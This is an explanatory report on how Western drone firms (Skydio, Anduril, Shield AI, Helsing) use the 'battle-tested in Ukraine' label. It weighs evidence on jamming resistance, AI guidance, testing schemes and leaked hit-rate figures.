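# Western defense startups and the claim "battle-tested in Ukraine"

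## What "battle-tested in Ukraine" means and how a company earns the label

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to the first war in which armies fly drones by the million. It also gave Western makers of drones and military software a place to try their products against a well-equipped enemy. Many now advertise those products as "battle-tested in Ukraine" or "combat-proven", meaning that they have been used in war. A company can apply the label to a drone that flew twice and crashed as well as to one that flew hundreds of missions, because no agreed standard specifies how much use is required or how well the product must have performed.

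Three American startups and a German one cite Ukraine when they sell elsewhere. Skydio, founded in 2014 and probably the largest drone maker in the United States, builds small reconnaissance drones, which find and watch targets and fly home. Anduril sells a wide range of drones and anti-drone weapons. Shield AI makes the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that takes off vertically, and Hivemind, the software that flies it. Helsing, the German company, began with military AI software and now also sells strike drones, which carry a warhead and destroy themselves when they hit a target.

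For American firms, at least, most of the money is outside Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent's *‘Battle-tested in Ukraine’*, an investigation from late 2024, reports that Ukraine accepts donated American drones but buys few, because its own cost far less. James Acuna, a former CIA officer who consults on drones from Estonia, told the paper that American companies could no longer field a drone without the label. In October 2024 Anduril cited its "success in Ukraine" when it announced new drone systems for the US military. Around the same time, it received a $250 million Pentagon contract for 500 anti-drone interceptors. Investors valued the company at $4.6 billion in June 2021 and $14 billion in August 2024. Rising international tension accounts for some of that increase, and nobody can say how much is due to the company's work in Ukraine. James Lythgoe, Shield AI's managing director for Ukraine,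 said in a statement published by Army Technology that a defence company's legitimacy is "earned on the battlefield". The US International Trade Administration's *Ukraine Country Commercial Guide*, which advises exporters, also describes the country as a "unique opportunity to battle-test weapons".

Buyers have a good reason to care, since few peacetime ranges can reproduce what Russian electronic warfare does to a drone.

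### Jamming, and what the AI is supposed to replace

An ordinary drone depends on two sets of radio signals. One set carries commands from the operator to the drone and video back. The other comes from navigation satellites such as GPS, and the drone computes its position from the timing of those signals. Electronic warfare is the use of radio signals to disrupt an enemy's equipment, and its simplest form is jamming. A jammer transmits a stronger signal on the same frequency, so the receiver can no longer pick out the one it needs.

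In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If an operator and a Russian jammer transmit at equal power, and the drone is 10 kilometres from the operator and 1 kilometre from the jammer, the jamming reaches the drone 100 times stronger than the commands do. Better radios hop between frequencies or use directional antennas, which helps but doesn't solve the problem. Satellite navigation is even easier to jam, because the satellites orbit some 20,000 kilometres up and their signals are extremely faint when they arrive. Strike drones are especially vulnerable because they fly towards the jammers, and trees and hills often block the line of sight to the pilot during the final dive. The link therefore tends to fail in the seconds when the pilot needs it most.

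Western firms were slow to understand this. Ivan Kaunov, a Ukrainian military drone pilot who later developed his own reconnaissance drones, told the Kyiv Independent that he had complained to Western manufacturers around 2022 about navigation failing under Russian jamming, and that one of them advised him to tighten the antenna.

The firms' AI is meant to work without the signals that jamming blocks. For navigation, software estimates the drone's position by comparing the camera's view of the ground with stored maps or satellite images, or by measuring how the scene shifts from one frame to the next. Errors build up with the frame-by-frame method, and map matching is hard over snow or water and in fog. For target recognition, a model trained on images detects, classifies and tracks vehicles in the video. Terminal guidance then keeps a strike drone on its chosen target at the end of the flight,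 even if the control link is gone. *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), a study from the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute, recommends satellite-free navigation and terminal guidance as the modules that keep drones effective under electronic warfare. Sales material can obscure the fact that a reconnaissance drone still needs a working radio link to send live video, even though it may find its own way home through jamming.

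A person still picks the target in most of these systems. KSE Institute describes military AI in Ukraine as "still mainly human-in-the-loop", meaning a human approves the action. Chomsky reports in *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed-type UAVs* that one Ukrainian interceptor automates 95% of the work of downing an attack drone, but the operator selects the target and gives the command to engage before the software takes over the flying.

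### Routes to the label

A company can try to get its product into the war by giving it away, but even then the product may never reach Ukraine. During Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, the American firm General Atomics offered Kyiv two of its Reaper drones, worth $32 million each, for one dollar. Transport would have cost about $10 million and upkeep $8 million a year, and the drones never arrived.

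More often a foreign government pays. The United States sent 700 Switchblade 300s, small strike drones made by AeroVironment, in an aid package early in the war. In 2024 Britain and Latvia ran a competition open to firms from any country in the coalition supporting Ukraine, with orders for the winners and larger orders to follow, according to Army Technology's *UK drone tender for Ukraine excludes China’s sector giants* (2024). The Government of Canada's *IDCC Unmanned Aerial Systems Request for Information* describes the reconnaissance drone Canada wanted, with a range above 120 kilometres, at least four hours over the target area and, as a goal, resistance to satellite-navigation jamming. Such a sale shows that a government paid and the drones were delivered, but it is weak evidence that they performed well. A year after the Switchblade 300 first appeared in Ukraine, the US Army said it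 would stop buying the drone, while AeroVironment kept citing "lessons learned" there when it announced sales to other countries.

Ukrainian makers try out their drones at remote ranges called *polihony*, many of which are far from any fighting. Acuna described a small trade in package tours to these ranges for Western companies. For 3,800 euros plus extras, a company got three days, help with customs, a driver, a hotel and a military unit to evaluate its drone, usually in Zhytomyr Oblast, west of Kyiv. He did not name a company that had bought a tour, so his account is evidence that this shortcut was for sale, but it doesn't show how many firms took it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone secrets lifted by EU firms promising fake battlefield tests* relays a similar complaint from the head of Skyeton, a Ukrainian drone maker. He told The Telegraph that some European firms flew a few times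 near Lviv, in the far west, and then called their systems "combat tested". Skyeton competes with those firms for contracts, so the claim calls for some caution.

A company earns the label most convincingly when a combat unit flies its product on real missions and tells the company what went wrong. Units write letters of recommendation, but Acuna considered them useless because, he said, there was no "gauntlet test" and everything depended on which brigade a company happened to know. He also dismissed claims that a drone had passed rigorous specifications set by the Defence Ministry, because Ukraine had no comprehensive national certification for drone testing. The Kyiv Independent pointed out that this informality also makes it impossible to show that a given company's drone has never flown at the front.

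Acuna's point about certification needs a qualification, because Ukraine does have a state procedure, called codification, that authorises weapons for its forces. The Defence Ministry codified 1,000 items between January and July 2026, 892 of them Ukrainian-made, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine built 90% of its newly authorized weapons itself* (2026). The ministry said all of them had passed tests and "confirmed their declared characteristics". A buyer can therefore learn from codification that a drone meets its maker's specifications, but not how it performed against the Russian army.

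### What "Test in Ukraine" changed

In July 2025 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology body, launched "Test in Ukraine" for foreign companies. A firm can take part in the trials itself, or train Ukrainian teams online and let them run the tests and write a report. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine invites foreign defense companies to test weapons on the battlefield*, military goods need a permit from Ukraine's export-control service, and a company whose equipment is wrecked may donate the remains or ship them home. Neither that article nor Innovation Agency Lithuania's *Testing opportunities in Ukraine*, a guide for Lithuanian companies, mentions a fee for Test in Ukraine. The guide does say that the Iron Range, a separate Ukrainian state service, is free and that foreign firms can apply, subject to extra security checks. The Iron Range gives makers time at military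 training grounds, with simulated radio interference, and ran more than 550 tests in its first year, according to *One year of the Iron Range* by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

The Defense Post's *Ukraine Turns Frontlines Into Testbed for Foreign Military Tech* reported that the scheme drew 45 applicants in its first month. Brave1's chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, said in Business Insider's *Western arms makers are lining up to test their weapons* (2026) that by May 2026 hundreds had applied and dozens were testing, some of them on the battlefield. In July 2026, Airbus signed an agreement to bring its technologies into the scheme (Airbus, 2026).

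Results are much harder to find than applicants. The first foreign participant, the German manufacturer Diehl, tested a ground robot at the training ground of Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade. Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation* describes the environment as "closely resembling combat", but the government's own showcase was still a trial on a range. Drone software from the British startup Occam Industries worked in early tests, but the European-made equipment carrying it did not suit the front, so Brave1 matched the company with Ukrainian manufacturers. As of May 2026, the software was on Ukrainian drones and on its way to the battlefield.

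Oleksii Vyskub, Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, told Business Insider that Ukrainian makers often update a drone every three months and that he could think of only one Western company, which he did not name, able to keep up. Soon after the scheme opened, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's commander in Europe, urged more arms makers to test in Ukraine. He said the few that had tried had either learned a lot or "decided to go home because they can't compete". *NATO Commander Urges More Arms Makers To Test Their Weapons in Ukraine* quotes his remarks, which Defense One reported.

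The scheme changes part of what Acuna described. A company no longer needs a fixer or a friendly brigade, and it can receive a structured report that includes performance data and soldiers' comments. But public descriptions of the scheme mention no pass mark. Hrytseniuk said that participants get the chance to call their products tested and, in some cases, combat-proven, without explaining the difference. The report goes to the company, which can publish only the favorable parts or nothing at all, so a sensible buyer would ask to see it.

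Ukraine can set a clear public standard that lets readers know what "passed" means. In September 2026, seven companies tested terminal guidance in a single scenario, which Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Two hits in three attempts earned a pass, and six of the seven companies passed. This standard is low, since a drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing. The ministry's account also doesn't mention any jamming during the trial.

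### Why outsiders can rarely check

Ukraine guards information about how weapons perform because Russian engineers could use a published failure rate to work out which of their jammers are effective. Ukrainian soldiers need authorisation to speak to the press, and the Lithuanian guide warns companies that what they learn in testing may count as a state secret. ArmyInform's *Ukraine launches first competitive tender for record procurement of Middle Strike drones* (2026) reports that when the Defence Ministry opened a large drone tender to competition in June 2026, it ran the bidding in a "closed environment" to protect sensitive information.

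Manufacturers and governments now have more access to combat data. Since March 2026, allied governments and defence companies have been able to use an online portal with more than two million hours of combat drone footage (Ritters, 2026, *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*). Up to 12 British firms may train AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, though the data cannot leave Ukraine's protected system (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). This access does not help reporters or taxpayers find out whether a particular drone worked. The public mostly has to rely on what companies choose to release, plus leaks and what soldiers will say anonymously. Acuna concluded that firms could deal in half-truths because "nobody can fact-check".

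Ukraine's purchases partly solve this problem. Odessa Journal reports that in 2026 the military began choosing drones by a rating based on combat data, and that products that show no effect receive no orders. A repeat order under that system should be stronger evidence than any test report. The lack of one is harder to interpret, because a drone can work well and still lose orders to cheaper ones. Bryan Sardoch, an American at the US-Ukrainian drone software company Bavovna.AI, told the Kyiv Independent that he would gladly take Skydio's X10 as a gift but would rather spend the money on several thousand cheaper drones.

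### Scale, and how to read a hit rate

Very few of the drones in this war are Western. In late 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, wrote that 96% of the million drones to reach the front that year were Ukrainian-made. *Rustem Umerov* (2024) gives the Defence Ministry's figure as 96.2% of all drones supplied to the forces. By Fedorov's numbers, about 40,000 drones were foreign. The Kyiv Independent reported that most of those were Chinese, which puts the Western total below 20,000.

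The newest comparable figure is 95%, from the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *95% of drones procured for the Defence Forces are Ukrainian-made* (2026). It covers only what the state procurement agency buys, so it presumably excludes drones donated by allies, and the small drop from 96% doesn't show a Western comeback. Both figures count units, so a V-BAT that costs about $1 million counts the same as a small strike drone that costs a tiny fraction of that.

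Companies and armies also quote hit rates, the share of drones that hit their target, but the figure depends on which drones are counted. In a hypothetical case, a company delivers 100 strike drones. Soldiers launch 60, and the other 40 arrive broken or stay in storage because the unit prefers something else. Jamming, bad weather and gunfire stop 30 of the 60, the other 30 reach the target area, and 15 hit. The hit rate is 15% of drones delivered, 25% of drones launched and 50% of drones that reached the target area, and all three figures are true. An army that paid for 100 drones should care most about the 15%. An engineer working on terminal guidance can reasonably use the 50%, because it isolates the part of the flight that the software controls. A sales brochure that quotes the 50%, though, leaves out every drone that jamming brought down on the way.

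## Skydio, Anduril and Shield AI: three American records under Russian jamming

Skydio, Anduril and Shield AI sent drones to Ukraine before they had a working way to counter Russian jamming. Each has since acknowledged that its early models had trouble there and says it used the experience to build something better. Shield AI has the best outside evidence that its fix worked. The evidence for Anduril conflicts, and the most telling statement about Skydio comes from its chief executive.

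### Skydio

Adam Bry, who runs Skydio, testified to Congress in June 2024 and mentioned Ukraine 65 times in his written remarks. He wrote that the US military had begun to field features, including more resilient communications, that Skydio developed with feedback from Ukraine and other customers. Two months earlier, as the Kyiv Independent pointed out, he had told The Wall Street Journal that Skydio's drones were "not a very successful platform on the front lines".

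Bry made that admission for an investigation the Journal published in April 2024. According to Fornusek's summary of it in *WSJ*, Skydio had supplied Ukraine with hundreds of drones, but small American drones in general had made little difference. Drone company executives, Ukrainian officials and former US defence officials called them expensive, glitchy and difficult to repair. Russian electronic warfare sent them off course, and some got lost.

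Bry's admission that his own product was unsuccessful is strong evidence, because a chief executive has no commercial reason to say so. He also told the Journal that every class of American drone had a reputation in Ukraine for working less well than the alternatives, though he had a reason to spread the blame. The investigation also recorded some successes in war-crimes investigations, search and rescue, and scouting. Much of that work can happen well away from the front, where there is less jamming.

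Skydio's newer drone is the X10, which also comes in a military version called the X10D. Bry's admission covers the drones Skydio had sent by the spring of 2024, and it would be unfair to apply it to a later model without evidence. His testimony does point to a change in the radio, the part that jamming attacks, but the US military can field a feature without having tried it against Russian jammers. Sardoch, the American at Bavovna.AI who would accept an X10 as a gift but would rather buy cheaper drones, was talking about value for money. He evidently expected the X10 to be useful but wasn't reporting on how it had performed.

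### Anduril's Ghost

Acuna, the former CIA officer, named Skydio and Anduril as the worst offenders for putting publicity ahead of substance in Ukraine, and was harsher about Anduril. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, told NPR in July 2024 that the company's hardware had been in Ukraine since the second week of the war. The early hardware included the Ghost, a reconnaissance drone that looks like a miniature helicopter.

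Reuters' November 2025 investigation, *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, cites a source with direct knowledge who said about 40 Ghost drones were sent early in the war. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the drone struggled against Russian electronic warfare, which frustrated Ukrainian soldiers. The source with direct knowledge said Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could derail a flight plan.

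Shannon Prior, an Anduril spokesperson, replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at first. The Journal's findings about other American drones support that. Prior also said Anduril delivered an updated model, the Ghost X, to the front in December 2023 and that it "proved that the lessons learned earlier in the year were addressed".

Evidence for this second statement is thinner. After Reuters asked for comment, Anduril published a blog post about its test failures, which Chomsky summarizes in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. According to the company, the Ghost X was a substantial redesign based on Ukrainian feedback, and it met new performance standards in Ukraine and in the US government's electronic warfare tests. Acuna called the original Ghost "an absolute failure" and the Ghost X "fine", but said that when the newer drone started failing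 too, Anduril turned to marketing instead of fixing it. Neither side gave a count of missions flown or aircraft lost, so an outsider can't settle the dispute.

The Kyiv Independent also asked five Ukrainian drone pilots and builders about Anduril, and none had seen its products at the front. One of them, a pilot at Vovchansk in the north-east, said he had never heard of the company before. This is good evidence that Anduril's drones were rare, but little evidence about whether they worked. Reuters' sources put the early deliveries at about 40 Ghosts and 100 of Anduril's Altius drones, while Ukraine sent a million drones to the front in 2024 alone. Five people could easily have missed Anduril's drones even if they all worked.

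More detailed figures on the Ghost X come from US Army exercises. In January 2025, a Ghost spun out of control and crashed near soldiers at Hohenfels in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it says it fixed. The company says that one brigade of the Army's 10th Mountain Division flew the Ghost X for more than 200 hours in nearly 400 sorties and did "300 percent" better against the opposing force than units without it. That percentage means little unless we know what was measured. A spokesperson for the division, Major Geoffrey Carmichael, praised the drone's performance in cold, high-altitude and hot conditions, but said that its power management in extreme cold needed work. These results suggest that the Ghost X is usable but has some faults, though they don't show how it copes with Russian jamming.

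### Anduril's Altius

Luckey made his boldest claim about the Altius, a winged drone that can watch targets or carry a warhead. In March 2025 he said these drones had "taken out hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets". Anduril sells two strike versions. The Altius 600M carries up to 3 kilograms and can fly for four hours, while the heavier 700M has a 15-kilogram warhead and a range of 160 kilometres.

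Those specifications come from Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, a summary of The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), which appeared in the same month as the Reuters investigation. It reports that Ukraine's security service, the SBU, abandoned the Altius in 2024 because the drones kept losing communication, missing their targets and malfunctioning. TurDef's *Ukrainian Security Service SBU Halts Altius UAVs' Operation* links the lost connections and the misses to jamming. It also notes that the SBU is known for precise drone strikes on important Russian assets, so Anduril can't easily blame an inexperienced customer. Both summaries are based on the Journal's reporting, so they count as one piece of evidence.

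Anduril sent about 100 Altius drones in 2023, according to two of Reuters' sources. The company's blog post said that electronic warfare early in the conflict left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15%. In Chomsky's account, that range describes drones in general and comes without a denominator, so it isn't a measured hit rate for the Altius. If it did apply to all 100, 10 to 15 drones would have hit something, and each hit would have had to destroy between $13 million and $20 million of equipment to reach even $200 million. Some air-defence systems and radars cost that much, so Luckey's figure is possible, but nearly every hit would have had to be on a target of that kind. The total would be easier to reach if Anduril had delivered many more drones by March 2025. The company says it has sent hundreds of systems to Ukraine in all.

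Anduril hasn't shown much in public to support the claim. The Polish aviation publisher Altair dates the company's first photograph of an Altius 600M in combat use in Ukraine to July 2025, four months after Luckey spoke. It shows a drone taking off at night. Ukraine's armed forces declined to discuss Anduril's equipment with Reuters, citing secrecy laws, so the company may have proof it cannot release.

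Anduril's public reply mostly concerned testing. Reuters had reported that two Altius drones crashed during US Air Force tests in November 2025, one after a nosedive of 8,000 feet. The company wrote that "we do fail … a lot", that it runs thousands of tests a year and that its critics "cherry-pick facts". In *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025), its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, said that established contractors were trying to knock the company down and would "fight dirty". Albergotti was fairly sympathetic and argued that if the worst charge against Anduril is that its products sometimes fail in testing, the company is doing very well.

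That's a fair answer to the crashes in Florida, since a company that never crashes a prototype is probably not testing hard enough. But the SBU was trying to hit Russian targets, not test prototypes for Anduril, and according to the Journal it gave up on the drone. Anduril responded to that charge only by saying that its drones had hit a significant number of targets.

The best evidence in the company's favour comes from Britain. In March 2025, the British government announced a £30 million contract, paid for by an international fund that it leads, to send more Altius drones to Ukraine for use in the Black Sea. The Defence Ministry told Reuters in November that Ukraine's navy had recently received them and "expressed their satisfaction". This is limited evidence, because the buyer reported it soon after delivery and the navy got the drones for free. It is still useful, because the navy is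 a different user from the SBU and flies over open water, away from the trees and hills that can block a radio link. The SBU's bad experience also came before the British order, so both reports may be accurate.

The contract doesn't show what an Altius costs. Chomsky's article gives the same sum, about $40 million, for the 100 drones of 2023, which would make them $400,000 each. But Reuters dates the contract to 2025 and says Britain did not disclose the number of drones, so that price is unreliable.

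Anduril has kept developing the product. Militarnyi's *In the U.S., a Black Hawk Helicopter Deployed a Swarm of Altius-700* (2026) describes an August 2026 demonstration in which drones launched from a helicopter found targets by themselves and exchanged data. Because the demonstration took place in the United States, it adds nothing to the product's record in Ukraine.

### Shield AI's V-BAT

Shield AI also began by donating aircraft that could not cope with jamming. Mathews (2025), in the Fortune article *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield*, cites the company's chief technology officer, Nathan Michael, as saying that the first V-BATs sent to Ukraine did not have Hivemind on board and weren't equipped to operate where the enemy could jam their communications or GPS.

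Engineers then spent about eight months putting Hivemind into the V-BAT. The software combines data from the aircraft's sensors into a model of the surroundings, then uses the model to navigate and plan a route without remote control. In principle, a V-BAT that loses its signals can continue its mission.

Shield AI brought the reworked aircraft to Ukraine in June 2024, where it flew against seven jammers for two days. Brandon Tseng, the company's president, said in Defense One's *US-made jam-resistant drones helped Ukrainians cut through Russia EW* that it flew within 1,000 metres of the jammers without being affected. Defense One also obtained a Ukrainian military report from that month, which found the V-BAT could work under jamming in ways other drones could not. Tseng said American and NATO sceptics still weren't convinced and wanted to see it work against the enemy.

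They got their demonstration in August, when a group of Ukrainian special operators near Dnipro tried the V-BAT because Russian jamming had neutralised their reconnaissance drones. According to Tseng, the aircraft took off about 40 kilometres behind the front, flew 100 kilometres past it and found Buk air-defence launchers, which the Ukrainians then struck with HIMARS rockets. Tseng has an obvious interest in the story, but a Ukrainian operator backed up his account to The Wall Street Journal, and Mathews reviewed Ukrainian documents that described both the jamming trial and a 60-mile mission against an air-defence system as successful.

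This is the strongest evidence for any of the three companies, because it includes a before-and-after comparison and much of it comes from the user. But the sample is small, and two successful trials show only that the V-BAT can work under heavy jamming, not how often it does.

Hivemind probably doesn't fully explain the V-BAT's performance under jamming, since the aircraft still needs a working link to send back its pictures. *Ukraine Using American Drones for Intelligence Collection Inside Russia* (Anzalone, 2026) reports that the V-BAT communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal. The terminal aims a narrow beam at the sky, which makes it harder for a jammer on the ground to drown out the signal. This describes the aircraft in 2026, and the equipment on board during the 2024 trials may have been different.

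### Sorties, missions and targets

On 17 April 2025 Shield AI announced that its team in Kyiv had completed more than 130 V-BAT sorties in Ukraine (ASDNews, *Shield AI Surpasses 130 V-BAT Sorties in Ukraine*, 2025). In December the company told Mathews that the aircraft had flown more than 35 missions in 2025 and identified more than 200 Russian targets. The two flight counts seem inconsistent at first sight, since the later one is lower by about a hundred.

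The two figures probably count different things. A sortie is a single flight, and the April total included flights for training Ukrainian operators. That running total had no start date and may go back to 2024, whereas the December figure covers one year. A mission can also take several sorties. In April 2025, for example, a V-BAT spent two days searching Russian-held territory south of Zaporizhzhia and helped destroy two headquarters from which Russian pilots controlled their drones. A V-BAT can stay up for about 13 hours, so that mission must have taken more than one flight.

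The mission count is the better measure of combat use, and it is modest. Shield AI had sent more than 16 V-BATs, most of them paid for by European allies. If all of them were available throughout 2025, they averaged about two missions each. Those missions may have been very valuable, since finding one air-defence launcher can justify many flights. Mathews writes that the company's drones have helped destroy some $400 million worth of Russian weapons, but she gives no source for the figure, and other weapons carried out the strikes.

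CBS News' *American-made technology guiding Ukraine's strikes into Russia* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, Shield AI was playing an increasingly important role in Ukraine's strike campaign. On a reconnaissance flight over the Black Sea in early March, operators spotted what looked like Russian soldiers and equipment at a gas field off Ukraine's southern coast. Anzalone quotes a Ukrainian drone operator who said that none of the unit's other systems could match the V-BAT's range, endurance or communications, and adds that attacks at least 30 miles beyond the front doubled in June. Operators credit the V-BAT with making more deep attacks possible, but Ukraine's supply of long-range weapons must also affect that number, and nobody has separated the two effects.

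A month before the CBS report, Reuters published a much less flattering account of the same aircraft, Jeans's *Drone crashes and severed fingers*. It found that more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's own fleet had been destroyed in testing or training over 18 months. At about $1 million each, the lost aircraft were worth some $50 million. In February 2026 the company announced that it was pausing flights for several weeks to find out why so many were crashing. Shield AI did not comment on these losses, but said that customers had had only 10 "operational mishaps" since early 2025.

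Jeans also reviewed a complaint by Jacob Miller, a former product manager, who alleges that Shield AI falsified or removed data in its crash reports and used the results to help win contracts, including Ukraine's. The company says Miller's claims lack merit, and Ukraine declined to comment. The allegations are unproven, but if true, they would be a good reason to distrust the company's own counts of missions and targets. They would cast less doubt on the results of the 2024 trials, for which there are Ukrainian documents and a Ukrainian witness.

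### Why the records differ

The companies' records differ partly because of which version of each drone was used. The V-BAT without Hivemind failed in Ukraine much as the first Ghost did, and a reporter relying on evidence up to early 2024 would have grouped all three companies together. An old model's failure is weak evidence against a new one. By the same logic, a company can't fairly cite a redesigned drone's success to sell a different product.

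The task matters at least as much. A V-BAT can fly at up to 18,000 feet and observe a target from a distance, while an Altius on a strike has to reach the target, often flying towards the jammers that protect it. A buyer can therefore infer little from the V-BAT's success about whether American software can guide a strike drone through the last few kilometres.

Price also matters differently for reconnaissance and strike drones. An army can spread the cost of a reconnaissance drone over every flight it survives, so $1 million may be reasonable for one that keeps returning, though the crash figures make that uncertain. A strike drone can be used only once. At a hit rate of 10%, an army pays for ten drones per hit on average, so an expensive strike drone is worth buying only if it hits very expensive targets.

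The three records also differ in who vouches for them. Skydio's chief executive admitted failure against his own interest. Ukrainian documents and operators support Shield AI's central claim, though not its totals. The government that bought Anduril's Altius drones reported that the navy was satisfied with them, but a security service reportedly stopped using them. A buyer considering the Altius would learn more from talking to both users than from anything the company has published.

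## Helsing's HF-1 and HX-2 strike drones: promises, failures and later use

Published success rates for Helsing's strike drones range from 25% to 100%. Some of the variation may reflect real improvement, but much of it comes from differences in what people counted and where the drones flew.

### Two drones and their orders

Helsing, founded in 2021, agreed in 2024 to supply Ukraine with 4,000 plywood strike drones called HF-1s. A Ukrainian partner built the airframe and Helsing supplied the software, according to Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*, which reports on a company press day in July 2025. By then Helsing had delivered 1,950 HF-1s, and Ukrainian troops had used "several hundred" of them.

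Germany paid for Helsing's contract with Ukraine. In a reply to opposition members of parliament, printed in Deutscher Bundestag's *Zum möglichen Einsatz von KI-Drohnen aus deutscher Ko-Produktion in der Ukraine* (2025), the German government refused to give the total cost because anyone could have used it to calculate the unit price of the 4,000 drones.

The HX-2, Helsing's own design, weighs 12 kilograms, has X-shaped wings and four electric motors, and carries a payload of up to 4 kilograms. The company gives its range as 100 kilometres. When it unveiled the drone in December 2024, Helsing (2024) promised "full electronic warfare and jamming resistance" and said it had developed and tested this through its experience in Ukraine. Two months later, it announced that it would build 6,000 HX-2s for Ukraine. Co-founder Gundbert Scherf spoke of "additional orders from Ukraine" and said NATO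 had important lessons to learn, as quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Defense tech company Helsing to produce 6,000 additional strike drones for Ukraine* (2025).

It is less clear who had agreed to pay for the 6,000. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that an international donor, which Helsing did not name, would pay. The German Defence Ministry said at the time that it had not committed to such an order, though Germany has since paid for HX-2 deliveries. According to Kyiv Post, Helsing later said that its contract with Ukraine had always provided for a switch from the HF-1 to the HX-2. Some HX-2s may therefore replace HF-1s that Helsing never delivered, so the two announcements' total of 10,000 drones could count some twice.

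### How an HX-2 attack works

The crew attaches the wings, connects the drone to a ground station and launches it from a catapult. In its publicity, Helsing talked mostly about software and mass production and said little about setup and launch. The Virtus, a competing drone from the German startup Stark, takes off vertically, so it doesn't need a catapult.

The HX-2 finds its position by using a downward-facing camera to match hundreds of terrain features to a map. Helsing advertised this method for use in daylight and in limited visibility.

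The second advertised AI function looks for targets in the video near the target area and classifies them. Helsing also said that one operator could control a swarm of HX-2s. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Black said that the drone can find targets by itself, whereas his crew normally flies to a target that a reconnaissance drone has found. He said it can't tell whether a target has already been destroyed.

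The pilot then confirms the target. Helsing said it could technically let the AI make this decision but leaves it to a person for ethical reasons. UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* describes the company's concept as an operator "on the loop", which usually means someone who supervises the machine and can step in. Black's crew had more control, because the drone attacked only after the pilot approved the target.

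The HX-2 then flies the final approach on its own at up to 220 kilometres per hour, using the third advertised function, terminal guidance.

The promise of "full" resistance to jamming isn't quite accurate, because the pilot needs live video to judge the target and a working link to approve it. A jammer that breaks the connection before the final approach can still stop the attack.

### What the leaked figures count

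On 19 January 2026, Bloomberg reported on an internal German Defence Ministry presentation dated 20 November 2025. Espreso's *Ukraine suspends orders for Helsing's AI drones following battlefield test setbacks* (2026) summarizes the report in detail. When Ukraine's 14th Regiment, a drone unit, tested HX-2s at the front, only 25% launched successfully. Three people told Bloomberg that mechanical problems with the catapult had affected the launches.

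This 25% is a launch rate, so it doesn't measure how often the HX-2 hit a target. The summaries also omit how many drones the regiment tried and whether a drone that took off on its second attempt counted as a success.

According to the presentation, AI functions were also missing. Both Helsing models were supposed to have terminal guidance, mid-flight guidance and visual target acquisition. Espreso reported that not all of these had been installed, while Kyiv Post's wording suggests that none worked. Either way, the regiment was testing a drone without at least some of the software that was its main selling point, so the test is a fair measure of what Helsing had delivered by then, but not of how well that software works.

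Bloomberg spoke to five people familiar with how the drones performed. Three said jamming near the front cut the drones' link to their operators, as Kutielieva and Balachuk report in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*.

About 40% of the HF-1s delivered were still in Ukraine's inventory, according to the presentation. Helsing had delivered roughly half of the 4,000, so about 800 were in stock. Total deliveries had barely risen from 1,950 in July, so most of those 800 had probably been there for at least four months. Bloomberg had earlier reported complaints in Ukraine that the HF-1 was expensive and ineffective, which could explain why they were still there. But about 1,200 had left the inventory, and troops had used only several hundred by July, so use seems to have grown since then.

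Nine days after Bloomberg's report, the German newspaper Die Welt published a hit rate for the HX-2 that is often given as 35%. The figure comes from a Ukrainian document sent to the German Defence Ministry. According to Militarnyi's *WELT*, the document recorded that the drone had hit its target in 5 of 14 cases, or 36%. The reasons given for the misses were unstable video, limited target acquisition and touch controls so rigid that operators had to make risky manoeuvres; Russian air defences were not the main cause.

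The 14 cases are presumably flights. If they include failed launches, they can't be the same set of drones as in the 14th Regiment's launch test, because 36% can't have hit a target if only 25% took off. If Die Welt's figure covers only drones that took off, and both figures describe the same period of testing, then about 9 of every 100 drones placed on the catapult hit their targets. This worst-case estimate depends on both assumptions and on a very small sample. With 5 hits in 14 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate is about 16% to 61%.

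Die Welt also published a figure that is easy to confuse with this one. IMI (2026), a German anti-militarist research group that opposed the German army's purchase of the drones, quotes the article as saying that about 40% of one unit's missions ended in "hits or near-hits". Nearly one drone in five crashed at launch or was lost in flight to jamming or technical defects. The quoted passage doesn't name the model, and it counts near-hits as successes, so the 40% shouldn't be used as an HX-2 hit rate.

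According to the same article, Helsing's staff visited after the first failures and spent nights preparing the drones with the unit. Several still crashed straight after launch, and others lost their connection after a short distance. A Ukrainian called Jura told the newspaper that the developers later compared the experience to a cold shower.

### Helsing's reply

Helsing told Bloomberg that it didn't know of the presentation, and it disputed the high rate of failed launches. It said "the hit rate of the first flights, which was officially documented, is encouraging", but that it was too early to draw conclusions about the drone's performance at the front. It also expected its test results to "translate well into high hit rates on the battlefield", including under electronic warfare.

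In a public statement on the same day, Helsing (2026) rejected the report that Ukraine was holding off on new orders. It said that more than six Ukrainian units had made concrete requests for the HX-2, and that the unit that tested the drone at the front had asked for over 1,000 more. According to the company, the drone had passed its tests at the front, was approved for use there and was in the army's central ordering system. Helsing also said it was delivering several hundred drones a month, and that the HX-2's hit rate had consistently been at or very close to 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. It said it welcomed scrutiny but would not tolerate "misleading reporting".

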